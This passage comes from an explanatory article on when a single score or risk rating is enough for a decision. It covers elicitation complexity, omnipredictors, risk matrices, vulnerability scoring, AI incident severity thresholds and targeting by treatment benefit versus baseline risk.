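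De Pastor's proposition gives a minimum for the loss. Suppose that escalating is better by at least γ in one set of cases, A₊, and worse by at least γ in another set, A₋, and that every case in A₊ has a lower score than every case in A₋. Then every rule that escalates above a cutoff has an expected loss of at least

γ × min(P(A₊), P(A₋)).

If the cutoff is high enough to exclude all of A₊, the rule loses at least γ on each case in A₊. If the cutoff is any lower, it is below all of A₋, so the rule escalates every case in A₋ and loses at least γ on each.

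For example, suppose the larger model costs 0.2 per task. Half the tasks are easy, and the small model does them just as well. Another 30% are of medium difficulty, and escalating them gains 0.5 per task after the cost. The hardest 20% fail with either model. With γ = 0.2, the minimum loss is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 per task. A cutoff just below the middle group results in exactly this loss, because it also sends the hardest tasks to the larger model.

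This has the same form as Zhang and colleagues' lower bound on the abstraction loss. Here, though, that loss is zero, because a rule with two cutoffs can escalate only the middle group and make no mistakes.

Another remedy is to predict the benefit of escalating and escalate when it is positive. In 12,000 simulated states, de Pastor found that a router trained to predict this benefit did better than a rule based on the small model's margin, a measure of how clear-cut its choice was. The router also took the task and the test conditions as inputs, and de Pastor cautions that the margin rule's failure doesn't by itself prove that its scores were in the wrong order. When computing time was expensive, the router did no better than always using the same model.

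### More than two outcomes

When there are three or more possible outcomes, one probability is usually not enough to choose the right action. The probabilities of n outcomes add up to 1, so specifying them all takes n − 1 numbers. That is one number for a yes-or-no outcome and two when there are three possible outcomes.

Suppose that an AI company's monitor reports a 0.6 probability of "harm" for two messages. One message has a 0.6 chance of coming from somebody planning an attack. The other has a 0.6 chance of coming from somebody in a personal crisis. Each has a 0.4 chance of being harmless. The company can answer normally, refuse, or reply with support and a way to reach a person who can help:

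| If the sender is | Answer | Refuse | Offer support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | −10 | 0 | −6 |
| In crisis | −10 | −8 | 0 |
| Harmless | 0 | −2 | −1 |

For the message that may be malicious, refusing is best, with an expected utility of −0.8. For the message that may come from a person in crisis, offering support is best, at −0.4, compared with −5.6 for refusing. If the two kinds of message are equally common and the company sees only the "harm" score of 0.6, it does best to offer support every time, for an average of −2.2. With the two separate probabilities, it would average −0.6. The abstraction loss is therefore 1.6 per message, and a better calibrated "harm" score would not reduce it.

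Two numbers are needed here because there are three actions. If the company could only answer or refuse, the single number

10 × P(malicious) + 2 × P(crisis) − 2 × P(harmless)

would be enough, because it is the advantage of refusing. In general, k actions need at most k − 1 such differences, whatever the number of outcomes. But a company that changes its actions or utilities will then need a new score, whereas with the probabilities themselves it would only need a new rule.

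### Counting the numbers

Counting how many numbers a summary needs is difficult because a single real number can hold any amount of information. For example, alternating the digits of the probabilities 0.31 and 0.62 gives 0.3612, which contains both. Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, point out that with tricks of this kind one number could encode any probability distribution. That number would technically be sufficient, but it would be useless as a score because a cutoff on it would mean nothing, so a useful count has to exclude such encodings.

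Frongillo and Kash do this by asking what a model can learn from a loss function, which is a penalty for reporting r when the outcome is y. A loss function elicits a quantity if reporting its true value is the only way to minimise the expected penalty. Squared error, (r − y)², elicits the mean, and absolute error, |r − y|, elicits the median. The elicitation complexity of a quantity is the smallest number of reports that a single loss function can elicit together and from which the quantity can be calculated. To rule out the digit trick, they mostly consider reports that, like the mean, are defined by linear equations in the probabilities.

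The variance is the standard example of a quantity that needs two numbers. Suppose two wards each expect ten patients tomorrow, but one always gets between nine and eleven and the other gets either none or twenty. They need different numbers of spare beds, so the planner needs to know the variance as well as the mean.

No loss function elicits the variance directly. Suppose one did. An outcome certain to be 0 and an outcome certain to be 1 both have zero variance, so 0 would be the best report for each. The expected penalty under a fifty-fifty mixture is the average of the two penalties, so 0 would also be the best report for the mixture, but the mixture's variance is 0.25. A planner can instead predict the mean of y and the mean of y², then subtract the square of the first from the second. Frongillo and Kash prove that at least two reports are needed if the possible distributions are varied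 enough. The distributions of a yes-or-no outcome are not varied enough, and the probability of a yes, p, is sufficient because the variance is p(1 − p).

The minimum of two reports assumes that the loss function scores each prediction against one outcome. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) shows that one report of the variance is enough if the loss function uses two independent outcomes from the same distribution, because ½(y₁ − y₂)² equals the variance on average. Repeating a laboratory experiment can provide two such outcomes. A hospital can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, though it might use outcomes from similar patients instead.

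How simple a quantity looks has little to do with how many numbers it needs. The probability of the most likely outcome and the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, are each a single number that people use to express a model's confidence. Frongillo and Kash find that, with n possible outcomes, the probability of the most likely outcome needs two reports, under a slightly broader definition, while the entropy needs n − 1. A model that predicts which of 100 diseases a patient has would need 99 reports to get the entropy right, as many as for the full list of probabilities.

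### Serving many decisions at once

A forecaster who doesn't know which decisions people will use a forecast for has to include enough information for all of them. Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024), in *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions*, give the example of a retailer who buys an item at a wholesale price c, which changes from day to day, and sells it for $1. The retailer does best to stock up to the point where the chance of selling another unit equals c.

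Suppose one shop always has a demand of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, while another has a demand of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first should stock 0.5 whatever the price. The second should stock 1 when c is 0.2 and nothing when c is 0.8. Both have a mean demand of 0.5, so a retailer can't choose the right amount to stock from the mean alone.

Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues call a set of averages, such as the mean of y or the probability that y falls in a given range, sufficient for a family of losses if it determines a nearly optimal action for every loss in the family. "Nearly" means within ε of the lowest possible expected loss. They consider outcomes between 0 and 1 and losses that never change abruptly with the outcome, known as Lipschitz losses. The number of averages depends on the family:

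| Family of losses | Averages needed |
|---|---|
| Any loss, if the outcome is yes or no | 1 |
| Squared error | 2 |
| All convex Lipschitz losses | about 1/ε^(2/3) |
| All Lipschitz losses | about 1/ε |

For squared error, the averages are the means of y and y². The mean of y is enough to choose the best report, but calculating the expected loss also requires the mean of y². For all Lipschitz losses, it is enough to divide the scale into intervals of width ε and give the probability of each. Convex losses, whose graphs bend only upwards, need fewer averages, and the retailer's losses are convex.

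With ε = 0.001, the last two rows are about 100 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The upper bound for convex losses also contains a logarithm cubed, and that cube is over 300 at this accuracy, so the guaranteed reduction may appear only when ε is much smaller. A reduction would still be valuable because the learning algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of averages.

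### Guarantees for cautious decision-makers

All these results assume that the decision-maker wants the highest average utility. Some people would rather have a guarantee, such as at least a 95% chance of a result no worse than v. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) study decision-makers who want v to be as high as possible, a goal known in finance as maximising value at risk. They prove that such people need prediction sets, which are lists of outcomes that contain the true one with a chosen probability, here 95%.

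The rule for using a set of outcomes is to choose the action whose worst utility over the set is highest. Suppose a message to the company has a 3% probability of being malicious, a 6% probability of coming from someone in crisis and a 91% probability of being harmless. Answering normally has the highest expected utility, −0.9, compared with −1.09 for offering support. But the set {crisis, harmless} has a probability of 97%, and within it the worst utility is −10 for answering, −8 for refusing and −1 for offering support. A cautious company would therefore offer support, which has a 97% probability of giving a utility of at least −1.

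Kiyani and colleagues show that the best possible policy of this kind always corresponds to some prediction set combined with this rule. But the best sets depend on the utilities, so a set designed for one decision may be a poor guide to another. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so a system could meet its 95% target while failing in far more than 5% of crisis cases, if those cases are rare enough. A company worried about this could require the guarantee to hold separately for particular groups of users, which Kiyani and colleagues mention as an extension.

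### Known probabilities and learned ones

The result for yes-or-no outcomes, the comparison of scores by refinement and both ways of counting how many numbers a summary needs all assume that the probabilities are known. Karlin and Rubin's theorem assumes that the likelihoods are known, and de Pastor's bound concerns the true expected benefit of escalating. All of these results describe what a correct summary could achieve, which may be much more than a model trained on a few thousand cases achieves.

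Kiyani and colleagues' proof that prediction sets are enough, and their formula for the best sets, also assume a known distribution. Their rule for using a set gives the best worst-case guarantee even if we know only that the sets contain the true outcome often enough, as long as the permitted failure rate is below one half. Their algorithm builds sets from a finite sample and keeps the promised failure rate even if the underlying model is poor, although a poor model leads to weaker guarantees.

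Learning the true probability of a yes-or-no outcome from data is impossible in general, so Gopalan and colleagues set a more modest goal in *Omnipredictors*. They fix a family of losses and a benchmark class of simpler rules, such as all small decision trees. An omnipredictor is a single score that, for every loss in the family, leads to decisions almost as good as those of the best rule in the class for that loss. The user chooses the action as if the score were the true probability, with small modifications, and doesn't need to retrain anything. If all small decision trees are bad at the task, though, matching the best one is worth little.

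Their method makes the score multicalibrated, meaning calibrated within many overlapping groups, such as women, people over 60 and smokers, as well as overall. This is enough for all convex losses that don't change abruptly, but it takes a lot of data. According to Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, even a later and less demanding method needed samples that grew as 1/ε¹⁰, compared with 1/ε² for a single loss. With ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, that is ten billion samples instead of a hundred. Okoroafor and colleagues replace full calibration with a weaker condition and need close to the number of samples required for a single loss, so one score can serve many decisions with much less data than it first seemed, at least for yes-or-no outcomes.

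An omnipredictor's scores may not be accurate as probabilities, however. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that its average prediction can differ from the true frequency by 0.25. Suppose that half the cases are bad, but in a pattern so complicated that no rule in the benchmark class can do better than guessing. A score of 0.5 for everyone is then an omnipredictor. Raising the score to 1 for all the bad cases and leaving the good ones at 0.5 can only improve decisions, because every change is towards the truth. The new scores are therefore still an omnipredictor, but they average 0.75 when only half the cases are bad. A hospital that wants to tell patients their risk, as well as choose their treatment, has to check calibration separately.

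## Likelihood and severity combined in one rating

Many rating systems multiply the probability of a loss by its size. Suppose a company faces one loss with a 50% chance of costing $2 million and another with a 1% chance of costing $100 million. The expected loss is $1 million in both cases, so a rating based only on this product is the same for both.

### When the product is enough

Let p be the probability of a loss and L its size, and suppose that a safety measure costs c and removes a share r of the expected loss. To a company that is neutral to risk, meaning that it cares only about the average result, the measure is worth rpL. The company should therefore pay for it when

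pL > c / r.

If c and r are the same in every case, this is a single cutoff on the product, so the product is enough for the decision. For example, if the measure costs 0.6 and halves the probability of the loss, the cutoff is 1.2, and the company should not take the measure for either risk.

Relaxing any of these conditions can change the answer for one risk and not the other. The company may not be neutral to risk. If losing 100 would bankrupt it, it might consider that as bad as losing 300 in small amounts. Halving the chance of the rare loss is then worth 1.5, well above the price of 0.6, while halving the chance of the common loss is still worth only 0.5. If the company is neutral to risk but the measure costs only 0.4 for the common loss, it should protect itself against that loss alone. If the price is 0.6 for both but the measure removes 80% of the rare loss, that reduction is worth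 0.8, and only the rare loss is worth protecting against.

Attitudes to risk can also make the rare loss matter less. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that the seriousness of a risk depends on the decision-maker's preferences as well as on probability and outcome. He represents these preferences with a curve from Kahneman and Tversky's research on how people choose. In his example, the badness of a loss of size L grows as L^0.7, so losing 100 is only about 15 times as bad as losing 2. For someone with these preferences, the rare loss is less than a third as serious as the common one.

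### Risk matrices

When exact figures are hard to get, organisations often sort hazards with a risk matrix, a table with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, usually a colour from green to red. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives three to eight as the typical number of bands on each axis.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of these tables and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Two hazards can get the same rating even though one is a far larger risk, and sometimes the smaller risk gets the higher rating.

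Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example of such a reversal from Cox's paper. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, MIL-STD-882C, both would arguably belong in the highest frequency band. A one-ounce spill is negligible, so the first leak gets a medium rating, while a 10-pound spill is marginal or critical, so the second gets a high one. But the first leak spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much as the second. The ratings are reversed because the matrix puts 840 spills a week and one spill a week in the same frequency band.

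Narrower bands would fix this example, but they can't remove the problem altogether. On a graph of likelihood against severity, hazards with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, which cuts through the matrix's rectangular cells. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that if a red cell and a green cell share an edge, some green hazards are larger risks than some red ones. This is because the curve through the middle of that edge has part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. A matrix therefore needs at least one colour between green and red to avoid this error.

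Cox adds two more requirements. A small increase in likelihood and severity should not take a hazard straight from green to red, and equal risks should have the same colour as far as possible. In a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only one colouring meets all the requirements. The top right cell is red, the left column and bottom row are green, and the other three cells are yellow. This matrix still ranks some pairs of hazards in the wrong order. If both scales run from 0 to 1 in equal bands, a hazard with a likelihood of 0.95 and a severity of 0.3 is green, with an expected loss of 0.285, while a hazard at 0.4 on both scales is yellow, with an expected loss of 0.16.

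The errors are worst when the most severe hazards are also the least likely, which is common because people have usually worked hardest to prevent them. Cox shows this with a matrix that has only two bands on each axis. A hazard in the low band on both axes is a low risk, and a hazard that is high on one and low on the other is a medium risk. If the bands meet at 0.5 and every hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, a hazard at 0.65 and 0.1 is a medium risk with an expected loss of 0.065, while a hazard at 0.4 and 0.35 is a low risk with an expected loss of 0.14. Every medium risk has an expected loss below 0.125 and every low risk has one above it, so picking at random between a medium and a low risk would be better than following the matrix.

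Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this effect in Canadian data on 12 kinds of infection from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), although the researchers had to judge the severities themselves. Within the low band, some risks were 1,000 times as large as others, but every infection rated medium was a larger risk than every infection rated low. The researchers found reversals only after they added four invented hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. The original data were a fairly easy test because none of the 12 infections was a high risk, probably because blood services had already dealt with the worst ones. The researchers conclude that a matrix should inform a decision but not drive it.

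### Ranking hazards within a budget

Many organisations fund their options in order of score, highest first, until the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, makes the separate objection that, even if every score were exact, this would fail to maximise the benefit when the options' benefits are uncertain and correlated.

A town can afford two of three flood defences, and its next big flood is equally likely to come from the sea or the river. Two of the defences are sea walls, each of which would avert a loss of 10 in a sea flood. The third is a dam, which would avert a loss of 8 in a river flood. The expected benefits are 5, 5 and 4, so ranking by expected benefit selects the two sea walls, which together avert either 20 or nothing. One wall and the dam avert either 10 or 8. They avert 9 on average instead of 10, but a town that could not recover from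 an unprotected flood would prefer them. Separate scores for likelihood and severity don't help with this choice, because they don't show which defences are useless in the same flood.

Differences in price cause a simpler problem. If the town has 10 to spend, a project that costs 10 and averts 12 may rank first, but two projects that each cost 5 and avert 8 would together avert 16 for the same money. Ranking by benefit per unit of cost would solve this problem, though not the one with the sea walls. Cox recommends comparing whole sets of projects, as investors do with portfolios.

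Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematics. Hillson (2019), in *Scoring schemes for prioritising project risk*, says that a 0.1 on his probability scale doesn't mean 10%, and that nobody can convert the product of two scores into days or dollars. He treats the product only as an index for ranking risks. This is a fair reply to Krisper's complaint that multiplying labels such as "high" and "moderate" has no mathematical meaning, but it doesn't answer Cox's objection, because the reversals Cox describes are errors of ranking.

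Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, values matrices because they promote discussion, make priorities somewhat more consistent and keep workshops on track. He argues that the critics' findings hold mainly within the scope of their studies, because he thinks a poorly defined matrix, examined apart from its inputs, does not reflect real results. He may well be right that matrices promote discussion, which Cox's proofs don't address. But a table that helps people talk about risks can still be a bad way to divide a budget. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, advises against qualitative risk rankings even in an emergency, preferring a very simple numerical model or experts who openly rely on their own judgement.

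### What banding discards

If an analyst calculates the expected loss and then divides it into bands at the cutoff for a decision, the label is as useful as the number for that decision. A matrix puts likelihood and severity into bands before combining them, which can lead to the wrong choice even in the decision the matrix was meant for. For example, a cell for probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5 and losses from 1 to 10 contains expected losses from 0.1 to 5. The company's cutoff of 1.2 falls within that range, so risks on both sides of the cutoff get the same label.

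Suppose a security team reviews every alert with a probability of attack above 0.1 and labels those between 0.1 and 0.5 "medium". Alerts with scores of 0.15 and 0.45 get the same label, which does no harm here because the team should review both. But the label causes trouble if someone uses it for another decision, even if the band's border is in the right place for review decisions.

The team then passes the labels to an engineer who decides which computers to disconnect. Disconnecting a computer gains 7 if there is an attack and loses 3 if there isn't, so the cutoff is a score of 0.3. Disconnecting has an expected loss of 1.5 at a score of 0.15 and an expected gain of 1.5 at 0.45. An engineer who knows the scores disconnects only the computer at 0.45, for an expected gain of 1.5. If she knows only that both computers are rated "medium", her expected gain is zero whether she disconnects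 both, neither or one at random.

The highest band often hides the largest differences, because it has no upper limit. Rozell gives the example of a scale for biological threats whose top category is a disease rate above 20%. An outbreak that makes 21% of people ill gets the same label as one that affects 90%.

### Software vulnerabilities

Security teams usually learn of more software flaws than they can fix at once. Many set priorities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the system and published version 4.0 in November 2023.

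The base score, the part people use most, measures a flaw's technical severity. It depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and how much the attack would expose or disrupt. It does not measure how likely attackers are to use the flaw or how much the affected computer matters to its owner.

A common rule is to patch every flaw above a fixed score, such as 7. Under this rule, a team would patch an isolated test machine with a 9.8 flaw that nobody has exploited, but leave payment servers exposed to a 6.5 flaw that criminals are already using against them. Changing the cutoff can't reverse this, because the more urgent flaw has the lower score.

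The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It uses a statistical model trained on past attacks, and FIRST released the fourth version in March 2025. EPSS would probably rank the payment server's flaw far above the other one, but it doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do.

Multiplying a flaw's CVSS score by the probability that attackers will use it somewhere in the world doesn't give a company's expected loss. A score of 10 doesn't mean twice the damage of a 5, and the worldwide probability isn't the probability that attackers will use the flaw against that particular company. To calculate an expected loss, the company has to add its own estimates of exposure and damage.

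Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, proposed replacing the number with a decision tree. Their method, developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, is called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers lead to a recommended response. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2022), later published a guide to its own version.

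According to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, the tree uses five facts: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, its technical impact, whether attackers can automate the attack, how important the affected product is to the organisation's mission, and how an attack would affect the public's well-being. SecurityWeek summarises the four possible results:

| Result | Who should pay attention | When to fix the flaw |
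|---|---|---|
| Track | Nobody for now | On the usual schedule |
| Track* | Staff may need to watch for changes | On the usual schedule |
| Attend | Supervisors | Sooner than usual |
| Act | Supervisors and leaders | As soon as possible |

For a single decision, people only need to know the best action, so in principle it is fine to give them an action instead of a number. The best action depends on who is choosing, and SSVC allows for this. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* distinguishes between suppliers, who write patches; deployers, who install them; and coordinators, who handle reports. CERT/CC's vulnerability team also uses separate decision trees to decide which reports to take on and what to publish. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* encourages organisations to adapt the trees but advises them to keep the input definitions, which makes it easier for one organisation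 to reuse another's findings.

CISA's four results differ mainly in urgency, so the tree can't be used to choose between patching a computer and disconnecting it. For flaws marked "Act", CISA expects groups within the organisation to meet and agree on a response. Each result also covers a range of priorities, so a team with ten "Act" flaws and time to fix three needs more than the label to choose among them.

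It is also unclear how much SSVC improves decisions. Spring and colleagues called their trees an informed hypothesis and invited others to test them. *What's New in SSVC* reports that NTT DATA and Yahoo have adopted the method, and that users can now choose ready-made decision tables. Adoption is evidence that companies find SSVC usable, but not that it prevents more attacks than CVSS or EPSS.

### Severity thresholds for AI incidents

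Governments have begun to require AI developers to report serious incidents, and severity often determines which ones count. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) studied which incidents such rules miss. They collected 27 candidate criteria from AI regulation and from fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight. A flowchart applies these in order to determine whether to escalate the incident for international coordination, send an alert, or discard it.

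They then applied the flowchart to ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence was available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. Five incidents ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in a discard. Ten cases can show how a threshold fails but not how often, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

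Harm that builds up from many small events is easy to miss. Thousands of people used the Grok image generator to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 pictures an hour. A single picture might score 2 or 3 on the study's five-level scale, and escalation for severity starts at 4. As with the one-ounce fuel spills, most of the harm comes from the number of incidents. The flowchart flagged this case because one of its criteria groups incidents with a common cause. Gomez and colleagues say California's AI law, SB 53, has no provision for this.

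Grouping only partly solved the problem. The Grok case and a set of cases of psychological harm from chatbots each scored 3 in several categories of harm, but neither reached 4 in any of them, and the scale has no way to add categories. The study still counts both as severe enough to escalate, so the assessors seem to have relied on their judgement of the total rather than the written scale.

A high threshold can also exclude serious single events. Gomez and colleagues read SB 53 as setting its limits at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both limits. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach in the EU's rules for financial firms, which set lower limits on several measures, including the number of clients affected, length of disruption and financial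 loss.

Thresholds based on actual harm overlook near misses. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm rated a 2 or 3, but an attacker could have caused harm rated a 4 or 5. A developer may also see that someone has stolen a model or used it for help with a biological weapon, but never learn what happened next. For such cases, Gomez and colleagues recommend escalating before anyone has confirmed harm, just as countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

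Harms with no clear beginning or end are the hardest cases. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. Treating this as an incident would trigger a permanent alert, but otherwise nobody would escalate it. They propose measuring the usual rate of such harms and escalating when it rises beyond a set tolerance, as banks do with fraud losses. This requires common definitions and continuous data, which only the developers could supply at present. If each developer sets its own baseline, it may treat a rate that is already too high as normal.

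## Risk if nothing is done versus benefit from acting

Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size is enough to decide on a safety measure when the measure removes the same share of every risk, but few actions do. A hospital, a college or a phone company may know exactly who is most likely to have a bad outcome and still not know whom it can help.

### Baseline risk and treatment effect

Statisticians separate the two questions with potential outcomes. Each patient has a pair of them: Y(0) is what will happen if the doctor does nothing, and Y(1) is what will happen if she treats. Let each be 1 if the patient has a stroke and 0 otherwise. For patients with characteristics x, the baseline risk is

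b(x) = E[Y(0) | x],

and the treatment effect, or benefit, is the reduction in risk:

Δ(x) = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | x].

If avoiding a stroke is worth V and treatment costs c, side effects included, the expected gain from treating is

VΔ(x) − c.

Baseline risk does not appear in this formula, so it helps with the decision only if it helps to predict Δ(x).

Nobody can observe a treatment's effect on a single person. Inoue (2025) explains in *The High-benefit Approach* that each person can receive only one of the two treatment strategies, so the outcome under the other is always unknown. If a patient takes a drug and has no stroke, the drug may have prevented one, or the patient may not have had one anyway.

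A randomised trial avoids this problem for groups. When treatment is assigned at random, treated and untreated patients with the same characteristics are alike on average, so the difference between their stroke rates estimates Δ(x). Ordinary records are less reliable for estimating Δ(x). If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, a good drug can look harmful. But records from before the drug existed are fine for estimating b(x).

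This probably explains much of the popularity of risk scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reviews automated decision systems in areas such as criminal justice, healthcare, education and social services. It finds that most rely on predictions of risk, which developers test for accuracy and not for whether people end up better off. Wisconsin's schools, for example, use a system to identify pupils who may drop out, and an observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on pupils' success. But at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising scheme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial.

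### When the two rankings disagree

Suppose a treatment cuts the risk of a stroke from 40% to 38% in one group of patients and from 20% to 10% in another, and a hospital has enough for 100 patients. Treating 100 patients from the higher-risk group would prevent 2 strokes, compared with 10 if the hospital treated the lower-risk group instead.

The risk score is correct for every patient here, but treating the highest-risk patients first is the wrong order. A hospital that knew the treatment's effects could correct this by treating patients with a 20% risk before those with a 40% risk. The same problem arises with the hardest tasks in de Pastor's cascade and with AI agents that are likely to fail.

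The order in which patients are ranked matters more when treatments are scarce. If the hospital has only 100 treatments, it has to know who would benefit most, whereas with unlimited treatments it only has to know which patients have VΔ(x) greater than c, and it might well treat both groups.

### When ranking by risk is right

Ranking by risk is right whenever benefit rises with risk. In the simplest case, the treatment removes a constant share r of the risk, so Δ(x) = r · b(x). If the drug prevents a quarter of strokes in both groups, it cuts the risk from 40% to 30% in one and from 20% to 15% in the other. The 100 treatments then prevent 10 strokes if they all go to high-risk patients and 5 if they all go to the others.

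Side effects don't change the order if they are equally bad for everyone, so a threshold on the risk score is still the right rule.

In *Individualized treatment effect was predicted best by modeling baseline risk*, Rekkas, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2022) reanalysed GUSTO-I, a trial that compared two clot-dissolving drugs in 30,510 patients with heart attacks, 2,128 of whom died within 30 days. Every model they fitted predicted that one drug, tPA, would have a larger advantage for patients at higher risk. The simplest model, which assumed the same relative effect for every patient, was adequate.

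"The same relative effect" means that treatment multiplies the odds of death by a constant, which is slightly different from removing a constant share of the risk. Suppose a treatment halves the odds. It cuts a risk of 10% to about 5%, a risk of 50% to 33% and a risk of 90% to 82%, so the benefit is about 5, 17 and 8 percentage points. The benefit peaks at a baseline risk of about 59%. For rare outcomes such as death within 30 days, nearly all patients are below that peak, where benefit rises with risk. For common outcomes, many people are above it, where benefit falls as risk rises, and those at highest risk may gain very little.

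### Reminders for students

Many college students in New York fail to renew their applications for financial aid on time. The City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural-science organisation, sent some students extra texts and emails with deadlines, tips and places to get help. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) analysed the results for more than 53,000 students in 2017 and 2018 in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*. In 2017, a random half of 25,167 students got the reminders, and 43% of them applied by the deadline, compared with 37% of the others.

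Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the university had been able to remind only half of the students. They could estimate this because reminders had been assigned at random, so whichever half a rule would have chosen, some of those students had received reminders and some had not. They tested each rule only on students they had not used to build it.

Reminding the students who are least likely to apply on their own would have raised the share who applied from 36.5% to only about 38.5%. The main alternative was to estimate the reminder's effect on different students with a causal forest, which averages the results of thousands of decision trees, each built to divide people into groups whose treatment effects differ as much as possible. Reminding the half with the highest estimated effects would have raised the share to 41.2%.

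| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Least likely to apply | Less than a third |
| Chosen at random | One half |
| Highest effect, according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Highest effect, according to a simple model based on baseline predictions | 75% |

Using the risk score to remind the students least likely to apply worked worse than choosing students at random. Even reminding those most likely to apply worked well. Athey and colleagues think that students unlikely to apply are also unlikely to be persuaded by a text message, and that a weak nudge works best on people already close to acting.

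The simple model in the last row predicts how likely each student is to apply without a reminder, then assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds by the same number. If that number were 1.3, a reminder would raise a student's chance of applying from 5% to about 6%, from 50% to 57%, or from 95% to 96%. Students in the middle gain most, so the model ranks them first. It ranks students using only the baseline prediction, and it did at least as well as the causal forest, although the confidence intervals overlap. The baseline prediction was a useful score once an experiment had shown how benefit depends on it.

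### Customers and blood pressure

Companies often try to keep customers by sending offers to those who seem most likely to leave. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tested this with two field experiments. According to the American Marketing Association, a North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal messages, and a phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Ascarza used the results to estimate how each customer would respond, given their history with the company. Choosing customers by this estimate rather than by their risk of leaving lowered the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points.

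In some cases, sending offers to the customers at highest risk of leaving increased the number who left, possibly because a message about renewal reminded them that they could cancel. A treatment effect can therefore be negative as well as small, and a risk score does not show when this is the case.

Keeping a customer is worth little if the offer costs more than the customer will spend. A later paper, *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, therefore ranks customers by an offer's effect on profit, after its cost. In two further field experiments, this ranking was significantly more profitable than competing methods. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) used experiments with nearly half a million customers to separate the effects of the customer, the campaign's design and its timing on the response. The benefit estimated from one campaign may therefore be a poor guide to the next, even for the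 same people.

*Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach in blood pressure management* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) combined data from two trials with 10,672 participants. Doctors had aimed for a systolic blood pressure below 120 in some participants, chosen at random, and below 140 in the rest. The researchers used a causal forest to estimate how much the stricter target reduced each person's risk of a cardiovascular event within three years. The average reduction was 1.65 percentage points among people with a blood pressure of at least 130, whom doctors would usually treat, and 9.36 points among people with a positive estimated benefit.

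These figures need caution. The two rules treat different numbers of people, so the comparison doesn't show how best to use a fixed number of treatments. The study also reports that 78.9% of the people with a blood pressure of at least 130 benefited from the stricter target, but that the group's average benefit was 1.65 points. If those who benefited gained 9.36 points on average, like the others who benefited, the target must have raised the risk of the remaining 21.1% by about 27 points. Harm on that scale is implausible, which suggests that the estimates exaggerate the differences between people. The researchers say that their results need validation.

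Exaggeration of this kind is common. In the student-aid experiment, Athey and colleagues compared the causal forest's predicted differences in effect with the actual ones. The slopes were between 0.55 and 0.79, where 1 would mean the predictions were the right size, so the real differences were clearly smaller than predicted. This matters more for deciding whether a treatment is worth its cost than for choosing the best half of the students to treat, which requires only ranking them correctly.

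A health insurance experiment in Oregon found no clear average effect on blood pressure. In newer studies of the experiment, described in Inoue's review, a causal forest identified a subgroup whose blood pressure did improve, mainly people with little or no previous healthcare spending. For depression, the insurance helped most among older people who already had many physical or mental health problems. The people who benefit most from a programme can therefore differ by outcome, so even the best ranking by benefit applies only to the outcome it was made for.

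### Five trials compared

Three fields are too few to show how often risk and benefit part ways, and researchers may be more likely to publish surprising results. Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, therefore applied one method to five existing randomised trials:

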